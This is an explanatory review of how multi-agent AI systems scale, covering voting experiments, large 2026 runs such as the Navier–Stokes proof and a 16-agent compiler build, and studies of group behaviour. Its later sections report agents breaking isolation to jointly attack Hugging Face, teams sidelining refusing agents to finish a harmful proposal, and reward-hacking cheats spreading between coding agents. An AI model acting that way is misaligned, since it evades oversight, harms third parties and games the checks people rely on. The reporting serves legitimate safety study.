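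The researchers counted independent contributions by measuring how widely the final answers were spread. They calculated the effective number of agents as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of variety) in bits. If thirty agents all give the same answer, the entropy is 0 and they count as one agent. If they split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 and they count as two. Agents split evenly among four answers count as four.

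In groups of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, discussion kept the effective number very low. However many agents took part, it never rose above about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on a set of open-answer mathematics problems. Without discussion, the effective number for 30 agents on the mathematics problems was about 6 and still rising.

The study also tested whether agents learn from what the others write. It compared real discussion with self-correction, in which each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and with a placebo, in which each agent saw answers to unrelated questions. On the mathematics problems, the placebo worked about as well as self-correction, and real discussion came within 3 percentage points of self-correction. Reconsidering an answer improved accuracy by up to 18 points, so most of the apparent benefit of debate came from having another try.

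A group that unanimously gives the right answer has an effective number of one, so a low number is not always a fault. On one of the multiple-choice sets, the agents agreed almost completely before any discussion, and with four options the number could not exceed four. For a vote, it matters more whether agents are right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, the mathematics groups reached a ceiling with or without discussion, because much of their variety consisted of different wrong answers.

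Only groups that mixed three different models avoided the ceiling. More rounds of discussion or fewer links between agents did not help. Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two votes, which suggests that the benefit of mixing can be modest. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that results from groups of two, three and five agents could predict the results for groups of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. An operator could run a small trial of this kind to see whether more agents are likely to improve performance.

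Discussion also requires disproportionately more reading as groups grow. Li, Gu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) tested groups of one to eight copies of a single model in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading all earlier messages, and the first copy then wrote the final answer. Two agents produce six messages, and the speakers read earlier messages 15 times in total. Eight agents produce 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times, so four times as many agents do about 18 times as much reading.

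Groups of the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, consistently failed to beat a single copy. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as agents were added. On abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers padded all the conversations to the same length with neutral text, so the later fall was not simply due to longer input. But each score is based on only 17 questions asked three times, so the percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Chance differences on a few questions could produce the same pattern.

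The effect also depended on the type of question. Llama-3.1-70B lost as much as 27 percentage points on formal reasoning questions between one agent and eight, while results on factual questions were less regular. A distracting or inconsistent step can break a chain of reasoning, but a group recalling a fact can sometimes outvote one member's mistake.

### The work of merging

Larger groups have the further difficulty of combining everything their members produce. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, examined 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. They treated each intermediate result as a claim and recorded when agents delegated part of the work, revised or contradicted a claim, or merged several claims into one.

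A cascade is everything that grows out of one initial claim. Most cascades were small and a few were enormous. Their sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a cut-off set by limits such as the token budget. With an exponent of 2.5, cascades above a given size are only about 32 times as common as cascades above ten times that size. Claims that attracted early attention attracted more later, so a small share of the agents did much of the work, and this concentration increased with the size of the group.

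As groups grew, agents delegated more work and contradicted each other more often, but the merging of results did not increase as much. Venkatesh and Cui call this an integration bottleneck. A large group can keep starting new lines of work and disputing old ones while few agents combine the results, and the unmerged work uses resources without improving the answer.

Venkatesh and Cui tested this explanation with a program that compared the amount of new activity in each cascade with the amount of merging, and made the agents combine their results when the gap became too wide. Task success improved, most of all where the gap had been widest, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone. However, the researchers gave larger groups larger workloads, with more subtasks that depended on one another, so their results show how well a bigger organisation copes with a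 bigger job rather than how much extra agents help with the same one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in software development. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Groups of 80 agents using two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

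Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles in advance, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, even those from models that merged most of their changes, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people could not follow.

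*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how token use changed as agents were added to similar work. Groups of 1 to 32 agents built eight kinds of web application, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose. They would have kept falling if the agents had divided a fixed job perfectly. Beyond about eight, each new agent added more tokens to the total than the average member was already using. These figures measure only token use, so they do not show whether eight agents built the best software.

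Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter design in which most communication went through a coordinator. It matched comparable systems in quality and token use but took longer to finish. A coordinator can reduce confusion in a group, but the other agents may have to wait for it.

### Anthropic's search for software flaws

Finding security flaws is much easier to divide among agents, because they can usually look for different flaws without waiting for one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they could all post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

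With the Mythos Preview model, the coordinated group found 266 flaws, nearly 13 times as many as the independent agents, which found 21. The group also used about four times as many tokens (27 million compared with 6.5 million), so it found about three times as many flaws per token.

The two methods also searched different code. Anthropic told the independent agents to look only at each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere. About half of the group's findings came from outside the core, leaving about 133 inside it. Dividing all 27 million of the group's tokens by 133 gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. The group's figure is too high, because it spent some of those tokens outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods similarly efficient at finding flaws in the core directories. Coordination may have helped,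 but much of the 13-fold difference came from a larger budget and a wider search.

Of the 275 different flaws found, only 12 appeared in both sets. The overlap is small partly because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, of which the group also found 12. Because the group missed the other nine, someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods.

Anthropic's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and the company expects such groups to eventually outperform uncoordinated search. Isolating the value of communication would require giving 45 agents the same 27 million tokens and freedom to search, but no forum. The quality of the model also mattered a great deal, as a coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

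The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. Unlike a voting group, which answers a single question, these agents had many separate flaws to find. The rate would have to fall once few flaws remained, but the group had not reached that point after 27 million tokens.

### Speed and intelligence

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from experiments on groups of agents that extra agents are useful for speed but add much less intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. Gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without better ways to divide them. Naam says that the data are limited and that new evidence could change this view.

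Naam cites OpenAI figures as a sign of diminishing returns. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. But a shortage of chips would also limit the number of experiments, so the comparison does not isolate what the extra agents contributed.

An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord supports the claim about speed. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by running in parallel they could in theory finish in about half the time. Ord also estimated that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

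This corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7 in the growth models. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. The estimate is based on performance on given tasks, so it may not apply to the pace of research, but it does not support the view that extra agents soon become worthless.

If Ord's ratio held for 10,000 agents, together they would perform as well as one agent that used 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each of them did. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours, so one agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match them. This extrapolates far beyond the small groups behind the ratio, but it shows that a large gain in speed can become a gain in ability. A single agent is unlikely to work usefully on one problem for six years, because the record of its work would grow far beyond what it can read at once. Even if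 it could, it might finish too late, because many goals have a deadline.

Some evidence goes against Naam more directly. In Kim and colleagues' financial tests, teams scored 63% and a single agent scored 35% with the same number of steps, so the teams solved questions that the single agent could not solve on that budget. Repeated attempts also solve harder problems where a verifier can detect success, as Brown and colleagues found with software bugs.

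Other results fit Naam's view well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, while groups of most Claude models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases. Groups of the newer Mythos 5 reached about 85%. Each group had all the facts between its members, so its errors came from how they shared and weighed the information.

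Naam's claim therefore holds best for questions that a group settles by discussion or voting, and less well for problems that can be split into parts or whose answers can be checked reliably.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of the groups in these experiments were small. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, the Fudan study eight, Bertalanič and Fortuna 30, and Wu and colleagues 32. Anthropic's largest group had 80. Venkatesh and Cui went up to 512, but also enlarged the workload. Naam extrapolates curves from experiments with up to about 100 agents to a billion agents, ten million times as many. New obstacles or new ways of organising the work could appear over that range.

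Many of the models were also old or weak. The Fudan study used models released in 2024, Kim and colleagues' newest were from 2025, and Bertalanič and Fortuna worked mainly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Mollick, who teaches management, expected that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies, but now thinks that AI can learn to organise work too (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026). This is one observer's judgement, but Anthropic's results with newer models in the game and hiring experiments support it.

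Some patterns persist with newer models, however. Kim and colleagues found that the relative merits of their ways of organising agents stayed similar on frontier models they had not used to fit their statistical model. A more capable agent will not help a team if the task has only three steps and each depends on the one before. Cooperation also did not improve steadily with general ability in Anthropic's game experiment, where Sonnet 5 shared code better than the more powerful Mythos Preview.

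The experimenters generally used prompts and fixed rules to make their agents cooperate, rather than training them to cooperate. Companies have since begun such training. Results from untrained groups fairly represent what an operator gets by connecting existing agents, but they may understate what a developer can achieve by training agents as a team. Training could especially help with the integration bottleneck, since a program that simply told agents when to merge already improved their results.

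Benchmarks also limit how large a gain an experiment can show. If a single agent solves 90% of the tasks, even a perfect team can solve only 11% more tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold on more existing benchmarks, and teams will look less useful on them. But an operator who wants to use 10,000 agents is likely to choose a problem that a single agent almost never solves. Such a problem is far below the threshold, where Kim and colleagues found both their largest gains and some clear losses.

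## Records of large agent runs in 2026

Controlled experiments have tested groups of up to a few hundred agents. Evidence about larger groups comes from real projects, mostly reported by the companies that ran them. These projects took on much harder problems than those in the benchmarks, but none tested the effect of group size, so it is difficult to tell how much the number of agents contributed.

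### From the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's 10,000 agents started out on several problems. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The company had been training a new internal model for four days, and it decided to try the model on every Millennium problem that was still open, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with other agents in the same group.

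The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the two official versions of the problem in which the flow always stays smooth, and other groups the two in which it can break down, so the agents did not all start with the same guess about the answer.

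One of the easier problems left out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Without it, the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can break down even when no outside force acts on it. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on.

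The researchers also encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and add them to new instructions for the others. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received such instructions. Keeping groups apart at first makes sense because discussion tends to make agents' errors more alike. OpenAI did not report a comparison with groups that shared ideas from the start.

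The 88 hours began with the launch of the first agents, so they include the work on the Euler equations. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, about 38 hours remained after that group finished. Averages over the whole period, such as 500 messages a minute, may therefore understate the pace of the final stage by a factor of two or more.

The agents wrote far more for themselves than for one another. Their 2.7 million messages averaged about 270 per agent, or one for every 48,000 tokens (roughly 36,000 words) the agents generated. A large group can evidently make progress without constant discussion, although the counts do not include how many agents read each message.

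GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model much less capable than the internal one, did the 17 hours of Lean work that followed. With Lean as the verifier, a weaker model could confirm what a stronger one had found. Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published how much the internal model costs to run.

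### What people contributed

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, split the agents into groups, shifted computing power to the most promising problem, moved ideas between groups and switched to a better version of the model partway through. Most of these decisions were about where to direct effort, and Codex helped combine ideas, so an AI coordinator might be able to take over part of this role. But the researchers' decisions could still have been crucial, since many of the agents would have kept working on other problems if the researchers had not acted on the Euler result.

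Human mathematicians had also supplied much of the strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution to the equations, but together they produce a flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had applied this method to the Euler equations with an outside force, but combining the layers made the force irregular, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine, this was the remaining obstacle, and the AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

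A far smaller team had also come close. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with several AI models for most of a year. Progress was slow until a breakthrough on August 15. A week later they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. They also reported an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. The OpenAI run is therefore stronger evidence that a large group can finish a line of research quickly than that it can start a new one.

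Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from news of this work, and whether private material the pair had entered into Codex had played a role, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours prompted its effort but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out, however, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

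In this run, OpenAI went from hearing a rumour to having a proof in about four days, using computers it already had. An outside supervisor would have had less than a week to learn about the effort. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars to get there first.

### Anthropic's search through DNA databases

Two and a half weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had made a discovery in biology. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biotechnologists already use enzymes of this family in gene editing, so a new kind could be valuable.

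Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why AI agents are suited to searching for unusual reverse transcriptases. Ordinary software can scan billions of sequences, but it looks for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody anticipated. A human expert can notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. The agents surveyed reverse transcriptases across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and could examine the surrounding DNA directly.

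The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study. One was a new family of enzymes in large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. This layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. In laboratory experiments, the repeated units were highly active during infection, but the system's function is still unknown.

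One copy of the model can notice a strange repeat in a single stretch of DNA. Yoon and colleagues trace this ability to particular internal signals in the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. Using many agents allowed the model to examine more DNA. Together, they worked for about 20,000 agent-hours in less than a day. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed more than two years.

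Checking the results is much slower than searching. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that human scientists perform all the laboratory work. People can test only a few candidates, so it matters a great deal how well the agents choose them. If the agents set aside a valuable system among the 3,480 they rejected, people may not notice the mistake.

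The novelty of the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre had studied the system for four years and that the team had often used Claude in that work. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times report published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

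Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the guidance as "only high-level direction from our scientists", which could mean anything from naming a large family of enzymes to hinting at the kind of pattern to look for. Two teams may also have found the same system independently, since anyone who examines the same viruses closely enough could notice the repeats. None of these explanations affects whether the enzyme system exists, but what the run shows about 950 agents' ability to make discoveries on their own depends on which one is right.

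### A compiler built by 16 agents

An earlier and smaller project at Anthropic ran into a stage that, unlike searching a database, did not divide naturally into separate pieces. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can execute. Over two weeks in early 2026, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, using 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens at a cost of just under $20,000.

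Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that tracked changes made the second choose another. The agents had no leader and sent one another no direct messages. After finishing a task, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with a fresh copy of the model. Nearly 2,000 sessions ran this way. Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving speed or writing documentation.

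At first the agents could share the work easily, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once it passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling smaller existing programs. They got stuck when they then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel was one large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and they achieved no more than one agent would have.

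Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler handled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files chosen for the new compiler, and an agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled a particular pair of files, and finding those required an additional method.

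This episode is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. The number of agents and the model stayed the same, but a better way of dividing the work made the other 15 agents useful. Carlini, not the agents, found the solution, and it depended on having a working compiler to compare against. Researchers trying to solve a problem for the first time often have no equivalent reference.

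The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of chip and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. But it relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC chips, and the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. New features often broke existing ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but did not fully succeed. According to a February post by Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that as AI takes over writing code, designing and maintaining software become more important.

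Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, though InfoQ's article is titled *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). Most of Carlini's own effort went into building the tests and the agents' working environment rather than writing the compiler. When the agents began to break working features, he added automatic checks on every change. He warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

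### The July incident

Agents can also pool their work when nobody intends it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages within days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that sharing results made the agents more capable and let them carry out an attack that might otherwise have failed. METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent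 root cause investigations*). METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

### How much the number of agents contributed

None of these operators compared their group with a single agent at the same cost. For Navier–Stokes, that would be impossible in practice, because 10,000 agents working for 88 hours amount to 100 years of work by one agent. But OpenAI could run 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages, to test how much communication helped. Running 100 agents on the same total budget would take about a year and would show how much of the advantage was speed. Running 100 agents for only 88 hours would show whether the other 9,900 were necessary.

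Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they worked gives a rough measure of each planned run's size. The figures for the compiler and Navier–Stokes are upper limits, calculated as if every agent worked for the whole period.

| Run | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 336 | 5,400 |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| DNA search | 950 | 21 | 20,000 |
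| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 |

The Euler proof took about as many agent-hours as the compiler, and less than a hundredth of the upper limit for Navier–Stokes. If its agents generated tokens at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, it would have cost roughly $40,000 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Because the Euler run was so much smaller, it is hard to know how many agents Navier–Stokes needed. Viscosity makes Navier–Stokes harder, but its agents had the Euler proof to start from. OpenAI chose to use 10,000 agents and has not reported that an attempt with 1,000 failed.

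The Navier–Stokes run used more than 600 times as many agents as the compiler project, while the average output per agent rose only from about 9 million tokens to about 13 million. But the models had also improved greatly in the seven months between the two projects, so group size alone cannot explain the difference between a compiler and a Millennium problem.

The Navier–Stokes run presents the same difficulty. OpenAI describes its internal model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, but The Rundown AI notes that no controlled comparison has measured that advantage. The company also switched to a further trained version of the model before the run produced the proof. With the older version, the group might have taken much longer or never succeeded.

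Carlini had used the same task as a benchmark for earlier Claude models, which gives some evidence of how much the model contributed. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini does not report whether the earlier attempts used the same number of agents or the same budget, but the sequence suggests that better models mattered a great deal and that adding agents would not have been an easy substitute.

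The July incident is better evidence that agents can gain from pooling without human coordination, because no person assigned the agents to groups or moved ideas between them. Anderson suggests one possible reason is that a message from another agent can prompt a model to connect findings from different fields. Current models rarely do this unprompted, even when they have the necessary knowledge and can follow the connection once someone asks.

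Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the July agents behaved less like a swarm than like a human tribe, which builds up shared knowledge and keeps it over time. Hanson makes a similar point about accumulated knowledge, but Morris's comparison rests on one episode that lasted days. Agents trained on human writing may also imitate the customs of human groups without gaining the same benefits.

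Outsiders know more about this incident than about the planned runs. Greenblatt and the other investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but almost all of the material came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that part of the compromise continued after July 13. The investigation covered neither, so it may have missed how the agents' cooperation began. It also had no comparison group of agents that faced the same tasks without contact with each other.

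### Which runs become public

Companies have more reason to publish a proof or a discovery than an expensive run that found nothing. If a company tries six problems and has a 10% chance of solving each one, it has about a 47% chance of solving at least one. People who hear only about a success could easily conclude that the method usually works.

OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes partly corrects for this by giving totals for all the problems the agents attempted. More than half of the tokens, about 170 billion, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports success on only one of those, the Euler equations. But the effort was not a fair test of the other Millennium problems, because OpenAI moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

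Records also differ in what outsiders can check. Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean on the Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic has released the compiler's source code. Checking the proof or the code can confirm the result, but not the account of how the agents produced it. To judge how much people steered a run, outsiders would need to know what instructions people gave the agents and when. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used, which would help settle that question for one run.

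Routine testing would count failures and successes equally, but developers rarely test groups of agents before releasing a model. Anderson examined system cards, in which developers report a new model's abilities and risks. The only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found were Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

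## Experiments on how agents behave in groups

Developers rarely test groups of agents before releasing a model, so most evidence about how a model behaves comes from agents working alone. In 2026, several research teams tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups running on the same model.

### Teams under conflicting goals

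*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than a single agent did, but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. When some agents refused to work on a harmful consulting proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics nearly closed in two of three settings and stayed the same in the third. The researchers found no consistent gap for the OpenAI models they tested.

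Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause with five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to give up one of the two goals.

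In another task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The program was supposed to attract many views and avoid misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts for eight coders, who could not message one another. The table shows how the teams' average safety scores differed from a single agent's, in percentage points.

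| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A better model therefore does not reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another. Teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so they were not simply disobeying. But the same model chose differently in a team than alone, so an operator who had tested only a single agent would have expected the wrong choice.

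### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar in their teams. Coders finished their own parts of the sepsis program, but often nobody ran the whole program on real patient records. Some agents noticed that the program was missing cases but left the problem to a colleague, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it.

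To measure this, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the difference to 4 points, so they account for about 84% of the gap. On the news task, they account for only about 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers did not control which teams tested their programs, so some other difference between the runs could explain part of the association.

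Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

The best remedy was for the manager to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average by 32 points, which put them above single agents. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the safety lead's benefit was associated with agents more often testing the whole program, noticing missed cases and trying to fix them. The written requirements did not increase testing but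 seem to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

### How cheating spreads

Agents in a team can also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, with the predictions and analysis for each experiment fixed in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code to fool the test and to report any task they could not complete.

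When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The instructions also contributed to the cheating. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. But the record had a large separate effect. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in it, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1.

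Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Approval encourages copying, but agents can learn a method that passes the test even from a rejected cheat. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came early. After a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

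Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

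### Why group size is a risk of its own

A large group did not by itself make Vaid's agents cheat. When the record was empty, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 did in teams of seven. Size matters because a first cheat is more likely in a larger team, and more agents can then read it.

Even if cheating is rare, a large group is likely to contain an agent that cheats, for the same reason it is likely to find a rare solution. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one cheats is about 1% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 1,000.

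The cheat then spreads if agents copy it more than once on average. If k agents read it and each copies it with probability q, it leads to an average of kq new cheats. With q = 1%, six readers produce 0.06 new cheats, so the behaviour usually dies out, but 1,000 readers produce ten. The same model could therefore look safe in a small team and still cause a serious problem in a large one with a shared record.

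One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, zero cheats in 84 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, or 35 cheaters among 1,000 agents that see an accepted cheat. Resistance may also depend on the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small models to stronger ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in the paper's tests.

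Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on one model. The effect also had limits. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. But the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

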